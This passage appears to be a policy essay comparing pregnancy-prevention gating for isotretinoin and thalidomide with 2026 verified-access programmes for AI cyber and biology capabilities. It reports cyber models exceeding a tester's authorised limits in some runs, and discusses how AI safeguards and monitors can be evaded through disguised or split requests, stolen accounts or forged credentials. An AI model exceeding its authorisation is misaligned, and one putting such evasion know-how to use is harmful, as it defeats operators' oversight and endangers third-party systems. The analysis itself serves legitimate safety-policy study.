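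Even so, the programme's registry received 182 to 189 reports of pregnancy in each of the five reporting periods from 2017 to 2021, and more than 93% involved known fetal exposure. Of the women in these reports, 62% to 72% had conceived while taking the drug, and only 5% to 9% before the first dose. Under SMART, an estimated 13% of exposed pregnancies had begun before treatment. The comparison is rough because the timing is unknown for up to a quarter of the recent cases, but one would expect this share to fall under a programme that enforces pregnancy tests before treatment but cannot enforce contraception during it.

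Doctors most often attributed the pregnancies to the patient not using two forms of contraception (23% to 36%), followed by contraceptive failure (8% to 28%). Other patients had intended to abstain but hadn't. Women in the programme declared abstinence more often than any other method, and no laboratory test can confirm it. Matching entries in the database show only that doctor and patient gave the same answer. The entries may also be unreliable. *iPLEDGE Weaknesses* (2016), a review of patients' charts, found so much conflicting data that the researchers questioned whether the system worked.

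The monthly test shortens exposures. Where the dates are known, women typically stopped the drug 16 or 17 days after conception. But the label warns that any amount, even taken briefly, can cause severe defects, and the dermatologist Steven Feldman argued in 2006 that catching an exposed pregnancy early does not undo the harm. He also wondered whether repeated negative tests made some patients careless. Between one and eight women in each period became pregnant while taking leftover capsules, when no one was testing them.

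### Did the compulsory gate reduce exposures?

The most direct test comes from Kaiser Permanente, a health system that both insures and treats its members. In California it had records of patients under SMART and under iPLEDGE. Shin, Cheetham and colleagues (2011), in *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure*, compared the two periods and found no evidence that iPLEDGE had significantly reduced the risk. They had 29 exposures to work with, in 9,912 courses of treatment between March 2004 and February 2008, or about 2.9 per 1,000 courses. (The count of courses comes from *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy*, which reports a significant decrease, the opposite of the study's own conclusion.)

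Twenty-nine cases are so few that, if the two periods had the same number of courses, the exposures would have had to split about 21 to 8 for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. The study would probably have missed even a halving of the risk under iPLEDGE. *A risk management program aimed at preventing fetal exposure to isotretinoin* (2011) also describes a programme at Kaiser that documented a pregnancy test with each dispensing. If that programme was already operating in the SMART years, patients had something like a gate before iPLEDGE arrived, which left iPLEDGE less room to reduce exposures. So the study is decent evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence for or against a moderate one.

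National counts are much larger but harder to interpret, because the number of reports can differ from the number of pregnancies. Brzeziński and colleagues cite more than 4,600 reported pregnancies between 2006 and 2017, with a rate that peaked at 0.65% in iPLEDGE's first year and then settled at 0.3% to 0.5%. According to the Harvard Gazette, researchers found 768 pregnancies reported in the FDA's database of adverse reactions in 2006 and between 218 and 310 a year after 2011. Pregnancies were probably most likely to be noticed and reported in iPLEDGE's first year, when it began registering every patient.

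The later fall also has several possible causes. In an editorial covered in MDedge's *iPledge*, the dermatologist Arielle Nagler listed long-acting contraceptives, better education and fatigue on the part of people who file reports. HCPLive reported that she also said pregnancies might have fallen because women were having trouble getting the drug. Prescription figures give this some support. Americans filled over 1.4 million isotretinoin prescriptions a year around the time iPLEDGE began and about 825,000 in 2011. The two figures come from different sources, but a drop of that size could reduce the number of exposures without making any individual patient safer.

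Canada, by comparison, had no compulsory gate. Its programme recommended written consent, two negative pregnancy tests and two contraceptives, but left it to doctors to comply. A national research network followed 59,271 female patients in four provinces. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* (Mohammadhassanzadeh, Sketris and colleagues, 2020), a study of press coverage of that work, reports that the network found between 186 and 367 pregnancies during treatment, or 3.1 to 6.2 per 1,000 women, depending on how pregnancy is defined in the records. The annual rate didn't change between 1996 and 2011.

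Those women took 102,308 courses, so the Canadian rate is 1.8 to 3.6 per 1,000 courses, a range that includes Kaiser's 2.9. On this measure a voluntary programme did about as well as SMART and iPLEDGE together, which suggests that compulsion did not make a great difference. But the two studies identified pregnancies in different ways, and Canadian patients may differ from Californian ones in how they use contraception or how readily they end a pregnancy outside the records. Canada's rate stayed flat while American reports fell after 2006, which makes it less likely that the American decline was part of a wider change in behaviour. That comparison is also imperfect, because the Canadian figures come from medical records and the American ones from voluntary reports.

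In 2018 the European Medicines Agency revised its pregnancy prevention programme for isotretinoin and related drugs, adding a patient card and checklists for doctors and pharmacists. The revised programme is closer to the American programme of 1988 than to iPLEDGE. *Impact of the 2018 revised Pregnancy Prevention Programme* (Durán, Riera-Arnau and colleagues, 2023) analysed six databases in Denmark, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain using an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the months before a change and looks for a jump or a bend afterwards. It found no significant change in how many women took the drugs.

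For pregnancies, the study had only totals before and after the revision, not trends. The rates fell in most places, and in the Valencia region prescriptions during pregnancy fell from 0.75 to 0.42 per 1,000 users. Part of that fall may be an artefact, because the main analysis counted only pregnancies with a recorded end date, and some that began late in the study had not yet ended. Recorded pregnancy tests before treatment remained rare in Valencia, at 5.3% before the revision and 4.7% after it. The study suggests that new paperwork changed little, but it can't show what would have happened if European pharmacists had needed an authorisation number.

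### One in 6,000 against several per 1,000

STEPS recorded one pregnancy on thalidomide among about 6,000 women who could conceive, or 0.17 per 1,000. The isotretinoin figures are all higher, but they vary tenfold, partly because they use different units.

| Drug and programme | Pregnancies per 1,000 | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, STEPS, 1998–2004 | 0.17 | women registered |
| Isotretinoin, iPLEDGE registry, 2017–2021 | 0.6–0.9 | women with an authorised prescription in the period |
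| Isotretinoin, Kaiser Permanente, 2004–2008 | 2.9 | courses |
| Isotretinoin, US programme of 1988 | 2.8–3.4 | courses |
| Isotretinoin, Canada, 1996–2011 | 1.8–3.6 | courses |
| Isotretinoin, Canada, 1996–2011 | 3.1–6.2 | women |

The same pregnancies give two rates because a count per woman adds up the risk from every course she takes, and the Canadian patients averaged 1.7 courses each. The unit made a much larger difference in Valencia. There, 15,457 women took one of the drugs during the study, but Durán and colleagues divide by 117,247 "users" for the period before the revision alone, so they must have counted the same women many times. Dividing all 103 affected pregnancies by the number of women gives about 6.7 per 1,000, roughly ten times the published rates.

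The Canadian and Kaiser researchers also found cases differently, by searching medical records, while the iPLEDGE registry relies on doctors and patients to report them, as STEPS mostly did. The fairest comparison is therefore between iPLEDGE's and STEPS's own figures, in which isotretinoin's rate is about four or five times thalidomide's. Even that gap is uncertain, because at iPLEDGE's rate 6,000 women would be expected to have four or five pregnancies, and chance alone would produce one or none between 3% and 13% of the time.

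If the gap is real, the rules probably don't explain much of it. Brown, Kesselheim and Sarpatwari (2023) compared the programmes in *Analysis of risk evaluation and mitigation strategies for teratogenic drugs*. Both required patients to use two contraceptives from a month before treatment, take repeated pregnancy tests before the first dose and have a negative test every month. Thalidomide's programme also required weekly tests in the first month. Only isotretinoin's programme required both doctor and patient to record which contraceptives she was using, so it was the stricter of the two on contraception.

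The patients were very different, though. Most iPLEDGE pregnancies occurred in women in their twenties. Brzeziński and colleagues report that in Estonia the pregnancy rate was 6.6 per 1,000 treated women overall and 11.6 among those aged 20 to 29. Many of the 6,000 women in STEPS, by contrast, were probably close to menopause. Cancer and chemotherapy also reduce fertility, and seriously ill people tend to have less sex. It seems quite plausible that these differences made the average STEPS patient four or five times less likely to conceive than the average isotretinoin patient, which would account for the whole gap between the two registries. The twentyfold gap between STEPS and the studies of medical records would be harder to explain by age and illness alone. Part of it would probably come from pregnancies missing from the STEPS registry, and part from patients being more afraid of thalidomide.

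Even so, pregnancy is much less common among isotretinoin patients than among American women generally. IPMG reports that American women aged 15 to 44 have 45 unintended pregnancies per 1,000 each year, against fewer than one per 1,000 in iPLEDGE, but acknowledges that a direct comparison isn't possible. One reason is that a course lasts only 15 to 20 weeks, in which the general rate would produce 13 to 17 pregnancies per 1,000 women. The Kaiser figure is still only about a fifth of that. But the rate was nearly as low under the unenforced 1988 programme, so most of the difference must come from something other than iPLEDGE's compulsory restrictions.

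The number of exposed pregnancies depends as much on the number of users as on the exposure rate. iPLEDGE enrols more than 300,000 new patients a year, about half of them women who can become pregnant. Even at the STEPS rate, these women would have about 25 exposed pregnancies a year.

### The failure of December 2021

In 2021 the contractor that ran iPLEDGE's computer system decided to stop, and the manufacturers hired a replacement, which took over on 13 December. The companies couldn't transfer the old system's encrypted passwords, and user records did not merge properly with the new database. Many doctors, pharmacists and patients could not log in without help from a call centre, which was overwhelmed.

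Pharmacists were especially exposed to the failure because, from 13 December, their dispensing software could no longer request authorisation and they had to use the website or the telephone. Doctors also had to confirm a new risk category for every patient already enrolled. Pharmacists could not dispense the drug without an authorisation number, so the failure stopped treatment even for men, who made up nearly half of the patients and could not become pregnant.

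The FDA required the programme but did not run it. The FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, a page of updates for users, records that on 23 December the agency was "urging" the manufacturers to find a solution. By 14 January 2022 the agency had proposed two temporary fixes, and the manufacturers' group, IPMG, had answered that it could not introduce them quickly. The companies instead built a tool that let doctors email login links to patients, and said most users had regained access. The FDA wrote that significant work remained.

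### Home tests and the changes of 2026

The failure led the FDA to review the whole programme for burdens it could remove, and in March 2023 it took the results to its advisers. One of the main questions was whether patients could keep testing themselves at home, as they had been allowed to since the start of the pandemic.

The FDA's reviewers opposed home pregnancy tests and recommended tests in a doctor's office instead. At one large institution, 14 of the 89 patients who used home tests (15.7%) had falsified a result. In published cases, patients had sent in stock photographs from the internet, reused the same picture month after month, or edited an old one.

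This alarming figure measures faked test results, not pregnancies. With one to three pregnancies per 1,000 women, almost everyone who faked a result was probably not pregnant and wanted to avoid the inconvenience of a test. But some who fake results will eventually be pregnant without knowing it, and faking removes the only safe-use condition that someone else could verify independently.

The pandemic was a rough test of how much this matters. The FDA's reviewers noted that reported pregnancies had stayed stable, with 189 in the year to February 2021 and 184 in the next nine months. The monthly number had risen, but so had prescriptions. There were 0.9 pregnancies per 10,000 authorised prescriptions in the first period and 1.0 in the second, compared with 1.0 to 1.2 in the three years before. Home testing therefore caused no visible jump in the rate. However, iPLEDGE did not record where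 tests took place, so nobody knows how many patients tested at home, and a woman willing to fake a test may also be unwilling to report a pregnancy.

Most of the advisers voted to change the 19-day wait and the monthly counselling record for patients who can't become pregnant, according to MDedge's *Frustration over iPLEDGE evident at FDA meeting*. Since 2017 the wait had applied 173,311 times and uncovered 12 pregnancies, or one for about every 14,400 delays. In November 2023 the FDA told the manufacturers to drop the wait and let doctors accept home pregnancy tests. Citeline's *Isotretinoin REMS Modifications Show How Advisory Panel Can Push FDA* noted that the agency had gone further than it had seemed comfortable with in March.

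The FDA had by then abolished the clozapine scheme, but it kept iPLEDGE and approved these changes on 9 February 2026, to take effect on 8 August 2026. Tests before the first dose must still take place in a medical setting, because detecting a pregnancy then prevents any exposure to the drug. During and after treatment, a doctor may accept a home test but must have procedures to limit misreading and falsification. A woman who misses her seven-day window can take another test at once. For patients who can't become pregnant, doctors need to record counselling only at enrolment, and there is no longer a 30-day deadline to collect the drug.

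The changes the FDA ordered in 2023 also ended the registry's duty to record the outcome of each pregnancy. At least a third of the women were already lost to follow-up, and doctors already knew what isotretinoin does to a fetus. The registry is still meant to establish whether each woman took the drug while pregnant and what went wrong, but in 2021 only 59 of the 184 women agreed to an interview about the cause.

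## Verified-user access to AI models: how it works

AI companies first restricted cybersecurity capabilities to verified users in 2026, but the idea behind these programmes is a few years older.

### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argued that the developer of a risky AI model should let people use it without giving them a copy, rather than publish it or withhold it entirely. Shevlane compared this to a keycard that opens some of the rooms in a building. A model's parameters are both information, which anyone who has them can copy and alter, and a tool that can do useful work. Publishing the parameters gives away both, while hosting the model gives users only the tool.

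At the time, the debate about risky AI research was mostly about which information to publish. Shevlane thought this could not work for a technology with both good and bad uses, because no amount of information lets a user do only the good things. One of his examples was DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Anyone who found a replacement online could then use the model without restriction, while everyone else could not use it at all. A developer also can't take back a file it has published, or stop the people who have it from passing it on.

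Structured access requires two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. A developer can build them into the software, for example by training the model to refuse certain requests, or apply them through procedures such as vetting customers. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls by retraining the model, or by training a copy on its answers. The use controls on an open-weight model last only until somebody retrains it, so Shevlane thought structured access suited hosted models best.

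His main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Approved customers could send it requests but could not download it. OpenAI allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case. It could also monitor how customers used the model and cut off those who broke the rules.

One objection to gated access is that it gives the developer a great deal of power. Shevlane replied that publishing a model doesn't distribute that power, because each user becomes free to do as he likes but gains no say in what others do. He also doubted that free availability mainly helps the weak. Even if handcuffs are on sale everywhere, it is still the police who may lawfully make arrests. These are good reasons to doubt that open release is automatically fairer, but they don't show that a company should decide who gets access. Shevlane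 looked to outside rules for those decisions, such as government standards or a shared platform where an expert body would decide on access to many developers' models. In the 2026 programmes, the companies wrote most of the rules themselves.

### Project Glasswing

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.5‑Cyber for high-impact cybersecurity research* (2026). The programme gave cybersecurity researchers wider use of the company's models. In April its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further with a model that it did not sell to the public.

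That model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic let Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and several other large companies use it for defence (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). About 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The aim was to give defenders time to fix their systems before attackers had a similarly capable model.

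In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also joined. Each new partner first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's software could be catastrophic, and for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

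This was a sensible way to choose 200 organisations, but Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would need such tools. It also expected other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. It could not put Mythos on general sale because its safeguards were not strong and precise enough, and it knew of no other developer whose safeguards were.

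### One model under two names

Anthropic eventually settled on selling one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to its November 2026 product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is on general sale, with safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is available only to users Anthropic has vetted. The page gives the two models separate scores only where Fable's safeguards intervened. On a test of scientific research, for instance, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%.

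Anthropic has changed what separates the two versions over time. The first public version, Fable 5, blocked cybersecurity work that could serve either attack or defence. Fable 5.1 let ordinary users search for vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them. Anthropic said its new cybersecurity safeguards wrongly flagged 60% fewer harmless requests than the previous ones.

Some customers get the results of Mythos's work but can't direct the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a malicious user can steer the model directly. Since August, business customers have been able to have Mythos scan code they own. They receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but can't ask Mythos to write an exploit.

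OpenAI's public models have two protections against misuse in cyberattacks. Automatic screens check requests, and the models are trained to refuse some of them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an in-house test of removing the screens, using requests for advanced techniques such as getting past a login or chaining several exploits together. The public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of the requests with the screens on and 2.0% with them off, because it still refused nearly everything. OpenAI therefore trained a separate model for approved users, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95.0%.

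### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program was at first free and had a single level. *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, published by Anthropic, describes this version, which loosened the safeguards on two lines of generally available models, Opus and Sonnet. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into the programme, added Mythos and created three tiers. The table gives the terms as of early December, from Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*.

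| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
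| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

To get Defense Access, an individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work and accept the terms.

Red Team Access requires documents. A red team attacks a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. A company with its own red team must prove that it has a security programme, for example with a current certificate. It must also name the team's leader, confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide evidence of the team's skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. An outside testing firm can instead show an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public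 register, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and explain what work they can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, because Defense Access suits most companies that do so. Glasswing's existing members moved into the top tier without new approval for the models they already used, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders*.

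The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also listed reasons for rejecting an organisation. Anthropic considers the risk that capabilities will be diverted or that somebody could compel the organisation to give access. It is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

All three tiers prohibit mass destruction of data, attacks that overload a service, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious aim. Red Team users still face automatic blocks if they try to deploy ransomware or test high-risk safety systems.

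Anthropic requires participants to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. For Mythos models, the default period is 30 days. By default, staff also review cases flagged by automated monitoring. Organisations already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption for internal use. Anthropic plans to let others store the data on systems they control, with automated monitoring.

The login rules are meant to stop thieves from using a verified account. Defense Access requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and organisations must replace their API keys, the long passwords that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the second proof must be one that a fake website can't capture, and long-lived API keys are banned. The higher tiers also require background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network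 traffic. Organisations attest that they have these controls, so Anthropic partly relies on their word, but it enforces some of the rules itself. If an organisation that uses Claude through Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces lose verified access until it is back within the limit.

Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission for each service it offers to clients. These are normally services in which the firm's staff run the model and clients receive only the finished work. By December Anthropic had also begun accepting applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model, but not for products whose customers can. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

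### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

In June 2026 OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* listed three levels of access: the public GPT-5.5, the same model with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks. In August the company introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for penetration testing (authorised simulated attacks) and exploit development.

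Defenders with Blue approval, the lower tier, get looser safeguards on only some models. OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards for them on its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and on the newer GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2. Red users get looser safeguards on all of these models and access to models trained for cybersecurity.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, prove their identity and sign in with secure methods that include a physical security key. The account then stops accepting passwords and codes sent by email or text message. A user who loses every key and recovery code may permanently lose access to the account.

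According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organisation fills in a form and verifies its identity as a business through an outside service, Persona. OpenAI then runs its own checks and approves the organisation for Blue, Red or both. The controls start switched off, so an administrator must turn them on for chosen staff or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, people who sign in through ChatGPT must also turn Daybreak on before they make a request. OpenAI suggests testing the setup by asking the model for an exploit for a flaw that is already public.

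OpenAI announced a more capable model on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. It is a version of Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research, and OpenAI rates its cybersecurity risk as "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. The model went first to selected Red customers, and OpenAI planned to extend it to all of them within weeks. In late November, organisations still needed separate approval to use it. By default, programs can reach it only from network addresses approved in advance. OpenAI has also added cyber-specific monitoring and limits on requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure.

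OpenAI forbids customers to resell Daybreak or use it in services for outsiders. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes an exception for approved partners, who use the models on their clients' behalf. The company says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. That is far more than Glasswing's 200, although Glasswing's figure counts organisations rather than people.

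### Access to biology capabilities

Anthropic runs a separate access programme for biology, and approval for cybersecurity work leaves a customer's biology safeguards unchanged.

When Fable 5.1's safeguards block a biology request, the system can pass it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, according to the AI vendor IntuitionLabs. IntuitionLabs also says that an update in August 2026 reduced these diversions by roughly 85%. If the update left dangerous requests blocked, most of the earlier diversions were mistakes, but a filter that had simply become more lenient would produce the same figure.

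Anthropic worked with the US government to develop the access programme for Mythos 5.1's advanced biology capabilities, which was invitation-only in September. By November, life scientists could apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program to use Mythos 5.2. Earlier in 2026, when Anthropic offered grants for rare disease research, it also said that individual projects likely to run into the biology filters might be eligible for an exemption.

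### Anthropic's test of its own tiers

When Anthropic introduced its cybersecurity tiers in October, it published a test of them using Claude Opus 5.5 and CyScenarioBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. The model attempted each of ten challenges five times under each tier's settings, for 50 trials per tier.

Without verified access, the safeguards stopped all 50 trials at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34 (68%). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 succeeds 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, practically the same rate as under Red Team Access. Anthropic says the results make it confident that it can safely share advanced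 skills with more defenders.

The test is good evidence that the settings work as intended on tasks like these. The success rate was 68% for Red Team users, 8% for Defense users and zero for everyone else. But the test used only ten different challenges, so the result is less precise than it would be with 50 independent trials. If the trials were independent, 50 failures without access would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6%. If the five attempts at each challenge tend to have the same outcome, there are effectively only ten observations, and the limit rises to about 26%.

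The 46 trials stopped under Defense Access are also hard to interpret, because an operation that the safeguards stop at its last stage may already have given an attacker most of what he needed. The four successes matter too, because an attacker can try again, although repeated blocks might alert Anthropic's reviewers to his account.

A more serious limitation is that Anthropic tested the safeguards that apply once a user has access, but not the controls on who gets it. Each trial started from a given tier's settings, so the test could not measure how often Anthropic approves the wrong person or someone steals an approved account. The benchmark measures whether a model can complete an operation, not what happens when a user disguises a request or splits it into pieces that look harmless.

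iPLEDGE shows how large this gap can be. Pharmacists almost never dispensed isotretinoin without authorisation, but most of the reported pregnancies began after the woman had passed the gate.

The model succeeded about as often at the Red Team tier as with no safeguards at all, so the safeguards at that tier gave no protection against this kind of operation. Safety there depends on approving the right people and noticing when one of them misuses the model. For the same reason, the test cannot show how Red Team Access differs from Specialized Access.

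Companies also have a reason to publish tests that their own products pass. Anthropic did report the four successes, and nothing suggests the figures are wrong. But stronger evidence would come from outsiders who applied under false identities, or from a count of confirmed misuse among approved users. The benchmark also can't rank the two companies' models. Anthropic lists scores of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for GPT-6 Cyber, but notes that they come from different tasks.

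### The AI programmes and the STEPS rules

Most of the rules in STEPS have some counterpart in the AI programmes, although the match is often loose.

| Rule in STEPS | Closest counterpart in the AI programmes |
|---|---|
| The patient registers and signs a consent form | The user proves an identity and accepts the terms |
| A registered doctor decides whether to prescribe | The company decides, with the US government for Anthropic's top tier |
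| Negative pregnancy test before the first dose | Evidence of identity, security work and authority to test systems |
| Another test at least every four weeks | Company may review access at any time |
| At most 28 days' supply | Anthropic's limits on users in its two higher tiers |
| Two methods of contraception | Secure login and, in the higher tiers, controlled devices |
| Ban on sharing capsules | Ban on resale and on unapproved work for clients |
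| Confidential patient survey | Stored requests and answers, with monitoring |
| Return of leftover capsules | Withdrawal of access |

The most important thing the AI programmes lack is an equivalent of the prescribing doctor. Under STEPS, the doctor who decided whether to prescribe did not work for Celgene and had a professional duty to the patient. In the AI programmes, the company that sells the capability also decides who qualifies, and nobody independent of buyer and seller judges whether a particular customer needs it. The administrator who chooses which staff get access works for the customer. The US government's role in Anthropic's top tier comes closest to an independent check.

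STEPS was also subject to FDA oversight, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can change their rules when they like. Anthropic rewrote its programme in October and changed it again by December, mostly to cover more models and more kinds of work.

The pregnancy tests recur on a schedule, and a missed test stops the supply. Anthropic's help page sets no date by which an approved customer must prove its eligibility again. The seven-day limit on API keys reduces the damage from a stolen key but doesn't verify that the customer still does the work it described. A tester who left for a criminal group would keep access until the employer removed the account or monitoring detected a problem.

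Closing a user's account is only partly like having a patient return her leftover capsules. Returning the capsules removes the drug from her home, but a user who loses access to a model keeps any exploit it has already written.

The AI programmes also have several features that thalidomide's could not have had. The clearest example is Fable, a restricted version of Mythos that Anthropic can sell more widely, so most of its customers never have to go through the access programme. Celgene had no harmless version of thalidomide to sell, so every patient had to go through its programme, including men and postmenopausal women. A myeloma patient has to take thalidomide to benefit from it, but someone who only wants a list of flaws in her own code doesn't need direct access to Mythos.

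A provider can also check each request while the product is in use, whereas STEPS relied on what patients said between tests. Anthropic can stop an operation partway through, as it did in the 46 trials at the Defense tier, and review the stored record afterwards.

An AI agent can act on its own, a risk STEPS did not have to address. An agent testing one company's network may go on to attack another without authorisation. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits a tester sets, and monitors whether its behaviour matches the user's authorisation. In OpenAI's own tests, run without the safety instructions the company normally adds, GPT-6 Cyber exceeded its limits in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. At the lower rate, 10,000 runs would still produce about seven breaches, even if every user were honest and fully verified.

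## What the gate checks: pregnancy in one case, identity and purpose in the other

The argument for sale under conditions holds only if the gatekeeper can check that the condition for safe use is met. For thalidomide, a cheap laboratory pregnancy test did most of this checking without relying on the patient's word. An AI company wants to know who a customer is, which systems they may lawfully test, and what they intend to do with the results. Official records can confirm the customer's identity, but nothing comparable can confirm their intentions.

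### Who wants a true result

Nearly everyone involved in a thalidomide pregnancy test wanted it to be accurate. A woman who cheated would endanger her own child, her doctor would have to report the case, and Celgene could lose its approval. False results could come from laboratory error or bad timing, but rarely from fraud.

Isotretinoin shows that a shared interest in an accurate check isn't always enough to prevent cheating. Some patients faked their home pregnancy tests, probably in most cases just to avoid the bother. Testing in a doctor's office stops most of this, because someone who only wants to save time usually won't go to great lengths to fool a nurse. A malicious applicant for access to an AI model will go to great lengths, because he benefits only if the check gets him wrong, and he can prepare for it with forged papers or a real job at a security firm.

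A negative test couldn't show that a woman would avoid conceiving over the next 28 days. For that, STEPS relied on her promise to use contraception, which resembles a customer's promise to attack only systems he has permission to attack. If she broke her promise, though, she would usually test positive within weeks and her supply would end. An AI company has to detect a broken promise from what the customer does.

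### What identity reveals about purpose

OpenAI controls access to its Daybreak tiers through identity verification, account security, monitoring, approved-use restrictions and legal attestations, according to *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* (Shivam, 2026). Identity verification and account security establish who is using the model. The restrictions and attestations give the company grounds to act against customers who lie, but don't help it detect them. Only monitoring produces evidence of what customers do with the model, and it starts after they have access.

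Authority to test a system is harder to verify than identity but easier to verify than intention. A signed letter can prove that a network's owner has agreed to a simulated attack, but the permission covers only that target. A testing firm that takes on new clients every month would need new proof for each, and nobody can tell from an internet address whether its owner has consented. Anthropic therefore asks a corporate customer with its own red team to confirm that someone with authority approves each test, which leaves the checking to the customer.

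Intention is the hardest thing to check, because legitimate and criminal users can send identical requests. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. A defender needs the exploit to confirm that a repair has worked, while an attacker needs it to break into sites that haven't been repaired. In the example, the standard version of GPT-5.5 flags the conversation, and the user gets a suggestion to apply for verified access. OpenAI can't determine the user's intention from the request, so it bases its decision on who the user is.

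The objection is that verifying an applicant's identity reveals little about their purpose. A security professional may be honest when he enrols and start selling exploits a year later, and an intelligence service can supply applicants with genuine certificates and employers. Relying on these checks is like dispensing thalidomide based on a woman's age and medical history, without a pregnancy test. Those facts would predict pregnancy fairly well across thousands of women but would not rule it out in any one of them.

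Checking identity still has some value. Someone with a public record of reporting flaws is probably much less likely to be a criminal than an anonymous stranger. A user who has shown a government ID has given investigators a name, which should deter people within reach of the law but will do much less to deter someone whose own government employs him to break into foreign networks.

### Checking each request as well as each person

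Defenders of gated access can reply that the provider of a hosted model doesn't have to settle everything at enrolment, because it can check each request. A drug company can't check how each capsule is used. A month of requests may reveal more about a customer's purpose than his application did. If he enrolled to defend a hospital but keeps asking how to get past a particular bank's login page, the provider has grounds for suspicion.

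Screening requests is probably the best reply available, but it is weakest for the users with the most dangerous access. OpenAI acknowledges that screening cybersecurity requests can also block legitimate defensive work, and it removes that screening for approved Blue users on some models. Anthropic's safeguards likewise stopped none of the Red Team runs in its test of the tiers. Customers who pass the identity check therefore skip much of the request screening. Digital Trends' *AI agents are already breaking the rules in cyber tests* describes OpenAI as increasingly controlling access rather than expecting the model to refuse every dangerous request.

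Some request-level checks remain at the top tier. OpenAI monitors and limits the use of GPT-6 Cyber, and the model checks in with the company more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour, according to The Vanguard USA. These checks may well catch a customer who makes an outrageous request, but they are less likely to catch one whose requests look like ordinary penetration testing, because his tier is meant to permit that work.

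The checks also have to change when the product does. A pregnancy test that worked in 1998 would still work today, since neither pregnancy nor thalidomide has changed. But OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that its models' score on capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden string, rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025. A request that was fairly harmless in August, because the model would probably have failed at it, could have needed a check by November.

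A provider can sometimes avoid judging intentions by limiting what it hands over, as Anthropic does with its code-scanning service. It then mainly has to check whether the customer owns the code. But such a service doesn't work for a penetration tester, whose job requires the exploit itself.

### False alarms

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when what it tests for is rare. In STEPS, the pregnancy test was wrong about 0.2% of the time, but pregnancy was much rarer than that, so only three of the 72 women who tested positive were pregnant.

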